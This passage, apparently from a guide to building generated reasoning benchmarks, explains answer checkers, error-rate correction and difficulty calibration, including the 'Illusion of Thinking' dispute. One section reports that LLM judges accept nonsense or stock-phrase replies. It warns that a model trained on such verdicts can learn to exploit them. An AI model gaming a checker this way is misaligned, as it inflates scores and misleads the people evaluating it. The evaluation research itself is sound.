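| Numbers within a tolerance | Measurements and rounded decimals | Accepts a wrong number close to the key |
| Symbolic equivalence | Formulas, such as k(m − b) and km − kb | Fails on notation it can't read |
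| Test against the problem's conditions | Sudoku grids, plans, counterexamples | Accepts an invalid answer if the code omits a condition |
| Execution | Computer programs | Accepts a program that fails only on inputs nobody tested |

A tolerance makes sense only if correct calculations can give slightly different results, as they do after rounding. The apple problem has whole-number answers, so the checker should convert "54.0" to 54 and then require equality. To test whether two formulas are equivalent, an algebra system such as SymPy typically subtracts one from the other and tries to simplify the difference to zero.

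When a problem has many correct answers, a checker can test whether a submission meets the problem's conditions instead of comparing it with a single stored solution. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues, 2026) applies this to false mathematical statements made by deleting one assumption from a theorem. For example, "every prime number greater than 2 is odd" becomes false without "greater than 2", and the number 2 is a counterexample. The checker tests that the submission meets each remaining assumption (2 is prime) and that the conclusion fails (2 isn't odd). A language model wrote these checking programs, so an expert reviewed 177 of their verdicts on real submissions. Two of 101 acceptances and two of 76 rejections were wrong.

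Running a program to check it is only as reliable as the tests used. Gupta and Joshi report that expanding the tests in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, 80-fold cut measured success rates by as much as 28.9%. Ray's faulty code checker used only a few visible tests and the printed output, and it accepted all 16 incorrect programs in one set, while a checker with hidden tests rejected all 16. Ray and colleagues run each program in a separate process with a memory limit, but their system can't handle problems in which one input has several valid outputs. Those problems also require testing whether the output meets the problem's conditions.

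The program that reads the test results can also be wrong. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the checkers of 267 tasks from existing benchmarks and dropped 45 because of defects. In 35 of those, the code counted skipped tests as passes.

### Rewriting correct answers to test the checker

To measure false negatives, someone normally has to determine which rejected answers were correct. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoided this by rewriting correct answers in ways that can't change their meaning. If ½ is correct, then ½ followed by a full stop is also correct, so a checker that rejects it has made an error. Changes that do alter the meaning, such as adding one to the answer, test for false positives in the same way.

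Xin took 4,990 answers, 2,990 from existing mathematics collections and 2,000 written by a program to cover rare forms such as sets and intervals. The audit applied 43 kinds of change to these answers and ran four checkers, which gave 307,420 verdicts. Two checkers were configurations of Math-Verify, a widely used library from Hugging Face. The default configuration looks for LaTeX, and the other looks for plain expressions. The third checker cleans up the text and compares strings. The fourth tries an exact match, then a numeric comparison, then SymPy.

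A checker that doesn't claim to read a certain form shouldn't lose marks for rejecting it, so Xin scored each one only on the forms it is meant to handle. The audit also counted crashes and timeouts separately from rejections:

| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Rewrites that got any verdict | Accepted, of those with a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| String comparison | 95.2% | 100% | 95.2% |
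| Cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | 53.8% |

The cascade never rejected an equivalent rewrite. All its failures were crashes or similar breakdowns, and it never returned a verdict on sets or unreduced fractions. Its parser needs repair, whereas the other three checkers need better rules about which answers are equal. Counting crashes as rejections would hide this difference. It would also make a checker that crashes on every wrong answer appear to have no false positives.

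Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of Math-Verify's failures under the LaTeX setting and 74.1% under the plain one. Both settings accept `\frac{1}{2}`, the LaTeX for ½, but reject it when a full stop or line break follows it. The percentages depend partly on the mix of rewrites tested, half of which changed only whitespace or punctuation. The LaTeX setting rejected 37.2% of those rewrites and 37.5% of rewritten sets, so a benchmark whose answers are sets faces a similar risk.

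The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. About a quarter of the rewrites were in forms that the plain setting isn't meant to read, which explains part of the gap, but a benchmark's users would still get different scores from the same library depending on the setting. When Xin left out the 2,000 synthetic answers, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the cascade moved slightly ahead of string comparison. None of these percentages is an error rate on a real benchmark, because models don't produce every kind of rewrite equally often.

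The cascade's numeric step also accepted wrong answers. It allows a *relative tolerance* of 0.0001, so a submitted number x passes if |x − key| is at most 0.0001 × |key|. When the key is 10,000, the permitted difference is 1, so 10,001 passes. Xin's cascade rejected every off-by-one answer when the key was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the key was 10,000 or more. The false-positive rate averaged over all sizes was 16.0%, which does not show this abrupt change.

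The apple-box problems avoid this error because their largest answer is 10 × (20 − 1) = 190. But if an author makes them harder by allowing thousands of boxes, the checker becomes more lenient once answers pass 10,000, even though the arithmetic is harder.

### Errors on real replies

Studies of checkers report their errors in several ways, and it is easy to confuse them. Suppose a model submits 1,000 answers, of which 888 are correct, and the checker produces these results:

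| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 799 | 89 | 888 |
| Wrong answers | 1 | 111 | 112 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The *false-negative rate* is the share of correct answers that the checker rejects, 89/888 or about 10%, so *recall*, the share it accepts, is about 90%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, 1/112 or about 1%. *Precision* is the share of accepted answers that are correct, 799/800 or 99.9%. Precision depends on the model as well as the checker, because the checker can accept few wrong answers if the model submits few.

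In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured three rule-based mathematics checkers on replies to problems from four collections. GPT-4o judged which replies matched the answer key, and it agreed closely with two people on a sample of 1,000. On replies from one strong open model, all three checkers had a precision of about 99% or more. Their recall was 86 to 95% on three of the collections and 78 to 88% on the fourth, which had harder problems. On general science questions, recall was only 35 to 58%. One checker rejected 45° when the key was π/4, although the question asked for an angle.

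Recall was also lower for stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex problems that only those models can solve, where the rules mark correct answers as wrong. A checker like this therefore underrates the best models most. It is a good idea to design problems with short whole-number answers, which should cause far fewer of these errors.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, generated four replies to each problem in a large mathematics collection and had two language models re-examine 226,000 that a rule-based checker had rejected. Both models judged the answer correct in 87,000 cases, or 38.5%. A manual check of 200 of these found one mistake. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by differences in formatting and notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

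The 38.5% is a share of rejections, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all replies. It isn't a false-negative rate either. In the table above, 89 of the 200 rejected answers (44.5%) are correct, while the false-negative rate is 10%. To calculate that rate for their data, Xu and colleagues would also need the number of correct answers that the checker accepted.

Errors of this kind have affected public rankings. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) announced a re-evaluation of all 3,751 models ever submitted to the leaderboard because the mathematics grading had been faulty. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), in which experts re-graded physics benchmarks, distinguishes three reasons for lost marks: model mistakes, grader mistakes, and defective questions or answer keys. The grader mistakes came mainly from rules that didn't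 recognise equivalent forms of an answer. Benchmark authors should also distinguish these causes, because improving the checker doesn't correct a wrong answer key.

### Rules or a language model

A language model can also check answers by comparing the reply with the key, and it can match 180 minutes to 3 hours without a rule for units. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a model extracted and graded the answers. Strict string rules flagged 19 suspicious gradings in a sample of 200, and people who reviewed those 19 found that the model was right in 18.

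Model-based checkers, by contrast, tend to accept wrong answers. *VisualNeedle* (2026), a test of searching for details in images, accepts exact matches and uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge the rest. People audited 1,800 verdicts and found that this procedure had accepted 61 wrong answers and rejected 3 correct ones, which raised the average score from 44.06% to 47.28%.

Gupta and Joshi cite a larger difference on 500 MATH problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones. At those rates, a system that is right 80% of the time would score about 72% under the rules and 74% under the model, so the two checkers would seem equally good. But a system that is right 20% of the time would score 18% under the rules and 44% under the model. Under the model, the 60-point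 gap between the systems would shrink to 30 points. There are exceptions to the pattern, including a scoring model that accepted just 2.0% of incorrect answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

Model-based checkers sometimes accept replies that contain no answer. Huang and colleagues submitted several kinds of nonsense and manipulation to 16 of these checkers. One small mathematics model accepted a lone symbol such as "{" 44.4% of the time and a reply with the form of an explanation 77.9% of the time. The general model Qwen2.5-72B accepted at most 1.3% of the attacks in each of six main groups. But another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey tested the same model with single symbols and stock opening phrases and found an average false-positive rate of 66.8%. Checkers trained to give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning resisted Huang and colleagues' attacks much better. These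 errors are more dangerous when the verdict is a training reward, because the model being trained can learn to produce whatever the checker wrongly accepts.

Rules are usually the better choice for a generated benchmark because its author controls the form of the answer and can ask for a whole number, a grid or a list of moves, which code can check exactly and consistently. If the answer must be in ordinary language, a sensible compromise is to apply the rules first and have a model recheck only the answers they reject. Huang and colleagues found that this raised recall by about 3 percentage points and kept precision above 98% for most combinations. Xu and colleagues trained a small model for the same job, and it added 6% overhead to training. The second check can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it can correct false negatives but may add false positives.

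During development, a model can also help find gaps in the rules. If people read the cases where the model and the rules give different results, and correct the rules where needed, the final benchmark doesn't need the model.

Checkers written by language models often reject valid solutions. Yin and colleagues had 19 models write checkers from the instructions for tasks such as calling software tools or repairing code. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote checkers that accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of invalid ones, averaged over tasks. In the records the researchers analysed, about nine in ten false rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution they tested. One checker for a banking task rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted operations left out a harmless query, which the model's own tests had also left out.

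### Correcting the score

If the error rates are known, a short calculation recovers the true accuracy from the observed score. Let A be the share of answers that are really correct, O the share that the checker accepts, and FP and FN the false-positive and false-negative rates. The checker accepts a fraction 1 − FN of the correct answers and a fraction FP of the wrong ones, so

O = A(1 − FN) + (1 − A)FP = FP + A(1 − FP − FN).

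Solving for A gives

A = (O − FP) / (1 − FP − FN).

For an observed score of 80%, a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 10%, A = (0.80 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01 − 0.10) = 0.79 / 0.89, or about 88.8%. This matches the table of 1,000 answers, where the checker accepted 800 and 888 were correct. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that this is the classic formula for estimating how common a condition is when the test for it makes mistakes.

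The direction of the error depends on the true accuracy, A. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) that the observed score is too high when A is below FP / (FP + FN) and too low when A is above it. With a false-positive rate of 1% and a false-negative rate of 10%, the threshold is 9%, so the checker underrates all but the weakest models. The *VisualNeedle* audit implies a false-positive rate of 6.1% and a false-negative rate of 0.4%, which puts the threshold at about 94%, so the grader overrates almost all models.

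The two error rates are estimated from hand-marked answers, which adds uncertainty to the corrected score. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, the 1% false positive rate comes from 100 wrong answers, and the 10% false negative rate comes from 100 correct ones. If the rates were known exactly, the 95% margin of error on the corrected 88.8% would be about ±2.8 percentage points. Lee and colleagues' variance formula, which includes the uncertainty in the rates, gives about ±6.5 points. Most of the increase comes from estimating the false negative rate from only 100 correct answers.

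A small sample may also contain no errors of one kind even when the checker's true rate of those errors is above zero. If a checker rejects all 100 wrong answers in a sample, its false-positive rate could still plausibly be 3%. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) therefore treats the rates as uncertain even when the sample contains no errors.

### When the correction misleads

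The corrected score will be wrong if the checker's error rates were measured on a different kind of reply from those being scored. Suppose two models both have an observed score of 80%, and the checker accepts 1% of incorrect answers from each. Model A writes plain numbers, and the checker rejects 2% of its correct answers. Model B writes elaborate formulas, and the checker rejects 18% of its correct answers. Using the average rejection rate of 10% for both gives each a corrected score of 88.8%. Using each model's own rate gives 81.4% for A and 97.5% for B.

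Sharing rates between models can even reverse a comparison. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used language models to judge two small models' answers to biology questions, and in one comparison the correction with shared rates confidently favoured the wrong model. The formula divides by 1 − FP − FN, so errors in the rates matter more when this number is small. For one of Fiedler's judges, it was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. At 0.89, as in the apple example, a mismatch affects the result much less, though it can still change which model comes out ahead when the two are close. Fiedler recommends measuring the rates separately for each model before deciding whether to share them.

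Error rates that change with difficulty distort the comparison between easy and hard problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a model-based checker that rejected 0.6% of correct answers in the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% in the hardest. Smaller differences also matter. If a system solves 90% of problems at every level, and a checker with no false positives rejects 2% of correct answers to easy problems and 20% of those to hard ones, the observed scores are 88% and 72%, a decline caused entirely by the checker. Correcting both scores with the average rejection rate of 11% would slightly widen the gap, to about 99% and 81%.

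The corrected accuracy is sometimes impossible. With the same error rates of 1% and 10%, an observed score of 95% gives a corrected accuracy of 105.6%. This may be chance if the test is small. Otherwise the rates don't apply to this model, and capping the result at 100% would hide the problem.

It's usually better to repair the checker and score the stored replies again than to correct the average score for the checker's errors, because the correction can't identify which answers the checker misjudged. The correction is most useful for errors that remain after the repairs, or when marking enough answers by hand would cost too much.

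### What to test and report

Testing should begin before any model takes the benchmark. Xin's rewrites and Ray's deliberately misleading replies cost almost nothing to run, and Yin and colleagues add ways to find out whether the tests themselves are thorough:

| Test | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Submit the key, then the key with a full stop, a line break, a unit, a box or another equivalent form | Correct answers lost in extraction or normalisation |
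| Submit valid solutions that differ from the stored one | A checker that demands one particular solution |
| Submit answers that are off by one, at every size the generator can produce | A tolerance that is too loose |
| Submit an empty reply, a lone symbol, and a reply that mentions the key but concludes something else | Credit without a correct final answer |
| Submit the same reply twice, starting afresh each time | Verdicts that depend on chance, time limits or leftover data |
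| Delete one rule from the checker and repeat the tests | A rule that no test covers, if every verdict stays the same |

The tests should also expose three dummy checkers: one that accepts everything, one that rejects everything, and one that accepts only the stored solution.

Made-up replies can't show how often errors occur in practice, so people also need to mark a sample of real ones without seeing the checker's verdict. The sample should include accepted and rejected replies from every model and difficulty level. If false negatives are the main worry, people should mark a larger share of the rejections, but the error estimates must then weight the marked replies to restore the original proportions. For example, if the checker accepted 800 replies and rejected 200, and people mark 100 of each, every marked acceptance represents eight replies and every marked rejection represents two,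 so one wrong answer among the marked acceptances counts as eight false positives.

Xin recommends publishing a score with the checker's name, version and extraction settings, and the software it runs on. The report should also give the rule for replies without a readable answer and the number of such replies, with crashes and timeouts counted separately. It should include the counts used to calculate error rates, broken down by model and difficulty, and show a corrected score beside the observed one. Publishing the raw replies as well lets anyone who later finds a fault in the checker rescore them without rerunning the models.

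## Setting and calibrating difficulty

An author could try to make the apple-box problems harder by allowing more apples per box, more boxes or more damaged boxes. The allowed range for each is a *difficulty parameter*, a generator setting meant to make instances harder. *Measured difficulty* is how often a stated set of models or people fail on the instances. Raising a difficulty parameter doesn't always raise measured difficulty, so the author has to test the instances to learn how hard they are. For example, with 6 apples per box and 3 damaged boxes, a problem with 100 boxes requires computing 6 × 97, while one with 103 boxes requires computing 6 × 100, which is easier.

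Deveci and colleagues ordered ArgGYM's 15 levels by the structure of the problems and did not calibrate them against models' results, so a level 10 problem isn't necessarily harder for a model than a level 9 problem.

### Easy and hard settings in Reasoning Gym

Stojanovski and colleagues sort the parameters of Reasoning Gym into three groups. *Difficulty parameters* directly control complexity, such as the number of nodes in a network or the length of a word. *Structural parameters* determine properties of the problem, such as the types of constraint or the depth of a proof. *Stylistic parameters* vary the presentation, such as variable names and number formats, without affecting difficulty. In the apple-box template, the ranges of k, m and b are difficulty parameters, and the name is a stylistic parameter. A structural parameter would set whether the text gives the number of apples per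 box or only the total.

These groups reflect what each parameter is intended to change, but a parameter can have other effects. Proof depth counts as structural, yet deeper proofs are usually harder, and a stylistic change such as an unfamiliar number format may cause a model to make errors. An author therefore has to test the stylistic parameters too, to confirm that they don't affect difficulty.

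Stojanovski and colleagues chose an easy and a hard configuration by hand for nearly every task and compared the results. They report the following drops for two reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer:

| Domain | Drop for o3-mini | Drop for DeepSeek-R1 | One of the changes from easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 71.9% | 61.8% | Program-reading task: level 1 to level 2 |
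| Graphs | 33.8% | 29.6% | Shortest path: grids of 5–8 rows to 25–50 |
| Geometry | 33.1% | 11.8% | Polygons: 3–6 sides to 10–15 |
| Algorithms | 25.6% | 27.9% | Reading a matrix in a spiral: 2–10 rows to 25–50 |

The drops show that the hard settings are harder on average, but they don't show which domain is most sensitive to difficulty, because the settings changed by different amounts. The spiral task grew from at most 100 numbers to as many as 2,500, while the equation-solving task only went from polynomials of degree 1–3 to degree 2–3. The largest drop was in code, a category with just two tasks.

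Ordinary Sudoku has 30 to 50 empty cells in both the easy and hard configurations, and at least five other tasks also use the same values in both. In 4 × 4 Sudoku, the "easy" puzzles have 8 to 12 empty cells and the "hard" ones 6 to 10, so the hard puzzles give the player more clues.

Stojanovski and colleagues take the drops as a sign that models have "shallow competencies" and may apply solution templates instead of reasoning robustly. That may be true, but the hard spiral task also requires the model to copy at least 625 numbers without error. A faulty answer key could also add to a drop. The key for the rectangle-counting task ignores rectangles formed by overlaps. The hard setting raises the maximum number of rectangles from 10 to 15, which makes overlaps more likely and so probably makes the key wrong more often.

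### Search space and solver conflicts

The simplest measure of difficulty is the size of the problem, such as the number of cells in a grid. Size can miss large differences in difficulty, as it does in logic grid puzzles. In these puzzles, each of several houses has one value for every attribute, such as an owner, a drink and a hobby, and clues like "the person who likes milk is Eric" determine who lives where. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 of these puzzles, 40 for each of 25 grid sizes. Its generator draws a solution, lists clues that are true of it, and removes clues as long as a solver confirms that the puzzle still has only one solution.

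With N houses and M attributes, there are N! ways to arrange each attribute's values, so the *search space*, the number of ways to fill the grid before using any clues, is (N!)<sup>M</sup>. Three houses with four attributes give 6⁴ = 1,296 possibilities, and four houses with three attributes give 24³ = 13,824. Both grids have 12 cells, but the second search space is more than ten times as large.

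Lin and colleagues sorted the puzzles into four groups by search space and counted a puzzle as solved only if every cell was right:

| Model | Under 10³ | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7% | 28.9% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.3% | 22.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

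For every model here, accuracy fell from each group to the next as the search space grew, but the size of the search space didn't predict where the steepest drop would come. The two models without extended reasoning lost most of their accuracy between the first and second groups, while o1 and R1 lost the most between the third and fourth. Guessing can also solve some puzzles in the first group, because a puzzle with two houses and two attributes has only four possible grids, so a random one is right a quarter of the time.

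Two puzzles with the same search space can differ in difficulty because one has more helpful clues. To measure this, Lin and colleagues ran the solver Z3 on each puzzle 32 times and averaged the number of *conflicts*, the points at which the solver reaches a contradiction and must backtrack. A puzzle with no conflicts can usually be solved by direct deduction from the clues, while one with many requires trial and error. Most models struggled on puzzles that averaged more than 20 conflicts.

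The number of conflicts also predicted how much reasoning a model did. Up to about 20 conflicts, o1-preview, an early version of o1, used roughly 400 hidden reasoning tokens (words or pieces of words) per conflict. Above 30, its token use levelled off. This suggests that conflicts measure something relevant to language models, although the count depends on how Z3 searches, and another solver could give a different one.

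Measured difficulty also depends on how many attempts the model gets. GPT-4o solved 19.6% of the puzzles in the second group with one attempt. When Lin and colleagues drew 128 attempts and counted a puzzle as solved if any of them was right, it solved 92.9%. In the hardest group, the same change raised the solve rate only from 0.5% to 7.0%. With 128 attempts, the steep decline in accuracy therefore appears at harder puzzles than it does with one.

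### When more constraints make a problem easier

A larger setting can also make a problem easier, and random satisfiability problems are the standard example. In 3-SAT, each clause mentions three of the true-or-false variables. With ten variables, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings. Each clause rules out one eighth of them, so m random clauses leave 1,024 × (7/8)<sup>m</sup> on average:

- With 20 clauses, about 71 settings survive, and a solver soon finds one.
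- With 43 clauses, about 3 survive, and the solver may have to search most of the space.
- With 100 clauses, the average is 0.0016, so at most about one formula in 600 has a solution. Contradictions usually appear early in the search.

When large random formulas have about 4.27 times as many clauses as variables, half of them have a solution and a solver's running time peaks. An author who fixes the number of variables and tries to raise difficulty by adding clauses will therefore make the problems harder up to this ratio and easier beyond it.

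*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato et al., 2025) tests language models for the same pattern. It uses about 5,000 generated formulas with up to ten variables, presented as menus in which each diner's likes and dislikes form a clause. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well at low and high ratios but fell to about 10% accuracy near the threshold. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy also dipped there, but it was still higher than the other models' accuracy in the easy regions.

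The ratio of clauses to variables describes a family of formulas. For single formulas, Hazra and colleagues used the *satisfiability ratio*, the share of possible variable settings that satisfy the formula. A ten-variable formula with three solutions has a ratio of 3/1,024. Most of the models did better on formulas with a higher ratio, even among formulas from the same region, but the accuracy of R1, the strongest model, stayed about the same.

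The recovery at high ratios may be partly because nearly all those formulas are unsatisfiable, so a model that gave up and answered "no solution" would usually be right. An author can rule this out by reporting results for satisfiable and unsatisfiable problems separately or by fixing the proportion of each. The threshold is sharp only in large formulas. With ten variables the change is gradual, so 4.27 is only a rough guide to where the hardest problems are, and the author has to use the pilot test to find the actual peak.

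### Long solutions and small error rates

Solution length is another common measure of difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, N disks of different sizes sit on one of three pegs, and the player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2<sup>N</sup> − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length.

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability r and must list the full solution. If r is the same for every move, errors are independent of each other, and the model never corrects one, its chance of success is r raised to the number of moves:

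| Disks | Moves | Success if each move is 99.9% reliable | Success if each move is 99.99% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | over 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% |

The model in the third column is equally reliable at every move, yet its score falls from 97% to 2%. A steep drop in accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has lost a skill at some size. The last column shows how far a small gain in reliability can shift the drop.

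The independence assumption matters a great deal. Suppose instead a model works perfectly in half of its attempts and with 99.8% reliability in the other half. The average is still 99.9%, but the success rate at 12 disks is about 50%, because the perfect attempts all succeed and nearly all the others fail. The checker should record where the first error occurs in each attempt, as well as whether the whole solution is right, so that evaluators can tell which description fits.

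### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

In June 2025, a paper from Apple started a public argument about what such curves mean. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could control:

- the Tower of Hanoi;
- Checker Jumping, in which N red and N blue checkers swap places along a line, in at least (N + 1)² − 1 moves;
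- River Crossing, in which N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is present;
- Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The researchers ran 25 attempts at each size and allowed Claude and the DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator executed every move, and a solution didn't have to be the shortest.

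On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, but on medium ones the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which varied with the model and the puzzle, both groups' accuracy fell to around zero. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, although they were mostly far from their token limits. Even when given the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, they failed at about the same number of disks. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving skills and might face a fundamental limit.

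Shojaee and colleagues found that accuracy on each puzzle fell as the solution got longer, but solution length did not predict accuracy across different puzzles. Models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi problems that take about 100 moves, yet failed at River Crossing problems that take 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing examples are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training.

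#### The comment and its author

The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Many people took it for a serious rebuttal, and some thought it came from Anthropic, which makes Claude. According to its contribution statement, Alex Lawsen supplied the idea, ran the experiments and noticed the main problem with River Crossing, while Claude Opus did most of the writing. Lawsen had wanted to list Claude as first author, but the hosting site's rules didn't allow it.

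Lawsen had meant the comment as a joke and described it as full of errors, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. Kellogg (2025), in *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral*, quotes a post in which Lawsen calls it "obvious satire" that readers had mistaken for real research. Shin (2025), who had discussed it in a machine-learning journal club as the work of Anthropic researchers, later published a correction. Marcus, who is hardly neutral because he has argued since 1998 that neural networks struggle outside their training data, used the comment's origins to defend Apple's conclusions in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*.

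The comment is weak evidence for claims that rest on its own experiments or estimates. But its arguments could still be right even though it was written as satire, and other people can check some of them.

#### Puzzles with no solution

The River Crossing objection is correct. If the boat holds k people, N pairs can cross only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1, so a boat for three can take at most five pairs. Apple's original test used a boat for three with six or more pairs and counted every reply as a failure, including any that correctly said the task was impossible.

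In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues kept only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They explain that larger puzzles need a boat that holds four, which changes the structure of the problem, but they don't plainly say that the larger puzzles in the original version had no solution. They also point out that most models were already failing at three pairs, where an 11-move solution exists. That is a fair defence of their claim that the models did badly at River Crossing, but the results for six or more pairs were still worthless. Running a solver on the puzzles would have exposed the problem before any model was tested.

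#### Running out of room

Lawsen's second objection was that models failed at the Tower of Hanoi because the answers were too long. The first version of Lawsen's comment greatly overestimated the tokens required, partly because it assumed that models write out the full list of moves at every step of their reasoning. Lawsen later corrected the estimate to about 10 tokens per move for a single list. At that rate, 12 disks require about 41,000 tokens and 13 require about 82,000, so the 64,000-token limit prevents a complete answer only for 13 or more disks. Apple's revised paper leaves out puzzles with more than 12 disks.

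The limit can also matter for slightly smaller puzzles, because Apple's instructions asked for the complete list of moves in both the reasoning and the final answer, and two copies of the 12-disk solution don't fit. But the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and two copies of the eight-disk solution take only about 5,000 tokens. The corrected comment therefore offers a different explanation, that models stop before reaching the limit because they predict that the answer will be too long. Some replies did include a statement that the model was stopping to avoid excessive length. Stopping to save length can't explain the attempts in which the model made an illegal move, though, and Shojaee and colleagues found that the first error usually came early, at around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten.

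#### Accumulating errors

Early errors are strong evidence against a shortage of space, but they are expected if small errors accumulate. A model that gets 1% of moves wrong makes its first error at move 100 on average, however long the solution is. R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, which corresponds to getting about 99.3% of moves right. At that rate, it would solve about 3% of nine-disk puzzles, and a set of 25 attempts would contain no successes more than 40% of the time. The reported collapse at nine disks is therefore compatible with R1 being no less accurate per move than it was with eight.

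Shojaee and colleagues tested one form of this objection. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, and when R1 was rerun without this randomness, it collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. This rules out random sampling as the main cause, but errors could still accumulate, because a model that always chooses its most likely token can still be wrong.

Other results suggest that reliability per move did fall as the puzzles grew. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all five-disk puzzles, but with ten disks its first error often came around move 100, which would fit an error rate of about 1% per move. At that rate, it would have solved only 73% of the five-disk puzzles. With 12 disks, it sometimes failed before move 50. A constant error rate therefore explains part of the decline, but probably not all of it.

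#### Writing a program instead

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and reported "very high accuracy" without giving the number of trials or successes. In an essay reported by The Decoder, Lawrence Chan of the evaluation organisation METR similarly wrote that a model that can't list more than 32,000 moves in the required format can immediately write code that lists them. Chan added that writing less on a hopeless task may show good judgement.

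Shojaee and colleagues reply that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so producing one is weak evidence that a model can carry out the steps itself. Both positions have merit because the two tests measure different skills. Apple's version tests whether a model can follow a long procedure correctly and without tools. This skill is worth measuring, but it is narrower than the general problem-solving ability that the paper draws conclusions about, and a model may well have one without the other.

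#### The replication

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, running ten trials per setting. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the previous moves had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. This is further evidence against output length as the main cause, but accumulating errors remain a possible cause, since one wrong move in any request still ruins the attempt. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse, with trouble starting at four disks. The copies mostly made legal moves but got stuck in loops.

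River Crossing gave the opposite result. When the researchers used only solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably solved some with 100 pairs, while the hardest had five pairs and a boat for three. The 100-pair puzzles are easier because a boat for four allows a simple routine. One pair takes another pair across, comes back, and fetches the next. Every actor stays with the right agent, so no rule is broken, and 100 pairs need 197 crossings. With five pairs and a boat for three, there is no such routine, and few sequences of moves work.

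The number of pairs was therefore a poor difficulty parameter, even though it determines the length of the solution. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues compare the peak to the hard region of random satisfiability problems. Part of their explanation contradicts their own rule. They say that puzzles with more than five pairs and a boat for three have many solutions, but under the rule they have none. The result doesn't show that the models Apple tested would have solved the same puzzles. Those models had mostly failed with three pairs and a boat for two, while Gemini had little trouble with boats for two, so at least some of the improvement came from the change of model.

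### A scale based on results

Search space, clause ratios and solution length all describe the problem. *Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, instead estimates difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that a model with ability θ answers item i correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a<sub>i</sub>(θ − b<sub>i</sub>)</sup>).

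Here b<sub>i</sub> is the item's difficulty and a<sub>i</sub> is its *discrimination*, which determines how sharply the item separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73% when a<sub>i</sub> is 1 and 88% when a<sub>i</sub> is 2. Software finds the values of θ, a and b that best fit the results of many models on the same items. If guesses can succeed, as with the smallest logic grids, a further parameter sets a minimum probability above zero.

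For a generated benchmark, it's usually more practical to estimate one difficulty, b, for each setting than for each instance, because fresh instances have no history of results. The author can then plot b against the difficulty parameter. If b rises steadily, the parameter works as intended. If b peaks in the middle, as it does with satisfiability problems, the parameter needs a different scale.

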